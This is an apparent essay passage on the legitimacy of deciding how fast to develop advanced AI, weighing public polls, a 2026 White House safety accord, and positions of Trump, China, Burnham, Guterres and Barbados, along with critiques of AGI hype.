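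Even a perfect poll would measure beliefs and values together. Ruth and Walter disagreed about the risk and about whose lives count, but both voted for delay, so a pollster would have recorded the same answer from each. Polls can show whether a politician who claims to speak for the public does so, but not that the public's values are right or that people would give the same answer if they knew more.

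A majority also has less authority over who lives than over how to spend taxes. The 64 per cent who think AI is developing too fast can't consent for the patient, who may be among the 8 per cent. And Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people an AI catastrophe could kill.

### What governments have decided

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, companies are supposed to have four layers of checks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out:

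1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and make sure that the models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent directors oversees the rest.

None of these checks limits how fast models may improve. An auditor could confirm that every control works without asking whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The accord therefore implies that developers may make that judgement for everyone if they are careful. The signatories acknowledged that laws might eventually follow. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

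President Trump's opposition to slowing down rests partly on a factual claim. He likens the fear that AI will kill everyone to other supposed hoaxes, and if he is right, there is little risk to consent to. He also makes a value judgement about national advantage. He said of working with China on AI, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that there will be one winner and one loser, according to a Chinese report, 观察者网's *特朗普泼脏水* (2026). This leaves out the possibility that both countries lose. It also gives the contest with China more weight than many Americans do, since far more of them told AP-NORC that human control was highly important than said the same of that contest.

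China's foreign ministry, in the same report, calls for a global framework with the UN as the main channel, and says that a few countries or companies can't find a workable solution alone. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts even Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". The Chinese position implies that every state should take part, but not necessarily every person. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so they can't easily show that their citizens agree.

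Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, does appeal to elections. On 30 November 2026 he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants countries to agree on four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
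- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham treats human control as a condition that AI must meet, not as something to trade for cures. He hasn't proposed a speed limit, but he quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". If that happened, his first principle would require somebody to slow AI down, unless oversight could catch up. He also plans to seek agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Saudi Arabia, so elected governments wouldn't be deciding alone.

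Guterres comes closest to making speed depend on safety. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him as saying at a summit in Barbados on 23 November that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged countries to develop a common framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to see it through.

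EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports António Guterres's view that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it. His position implies that anyone who bears the risk should have a say. At the UN's first global meeting on governing AI, in July, 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion of the subject. Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. But it represents the world by country, so in its General Assembly Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

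Small countries could also protect themselves by refusing to use a company's AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the summit that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. This would give Barbados real power over the AI it buys, but it wouldn't protect anyone there from a catastrophe that began in somebody else's data centre.

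### Who framed the choice

Some critics object that the companies have already made the most important decision by defining the choice. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises about AI that can do any intellectual task are an unusually durable kind of hype. Ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment fairly soon, but a promise to transform civilisation at an undefined date is almost impossible to check now, so it can keep attracting investment for years. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that such promises make regulation look obsolete and let investors present extreme risk-taking as a duty to humanity.

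On this account, a debate over whether AI will save humanity or destroy it helps the companies whichever side seems to be winning. Either the public needs them to build AI because it will cure every disease, or the public needs them to build it safely because it may kill everyone. In both cases, hardly anyone asks who should own it.

The charge has lost some of its force since 2025. Belsunces Gonçalves doubted that such AI was technically feasible, but the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham says that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. People can therefore already check part of the promise. The companies also disagree about what to do. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief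 calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Many people who take the risk of extinction seriously, including those at Britain's AI Security Institute, don't sell AI.

These replies don't fully answer the criticism. Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta all signed an accord that leaves the decision about speed to the companies. Burnham told MPs that his warning came partly from conversations with the leading labs, so even an elected government may see the danger largely as the companies describe it. That is a good reason to look for options the companies have no incentive to mention, such as specialised medical AI, if it could supply many of the cures without a race to build superintelligence.

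One reader objected that Bostrom's comparison with surgery has a single planner decide on everyone's operation. Bostrom replied that a patient can learn from an analysis of the options and still make the final decision herself. He added that the processes that determine the outcome will probably not be morally ideal or fully legitimate, so the practical question is how each group might nudge them.

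This forecast is plausible, but some imperfect processes are much better than others. The patient would have more reason to accept a decision from a parliament that had seen the auditors' evidence and had to vote again in a year than one from six companies that signed a one-page document at the White House. The parliament could hear from her before voting and, if it chose delay, could pay for research into her disease and give her early access to experimental treatments.
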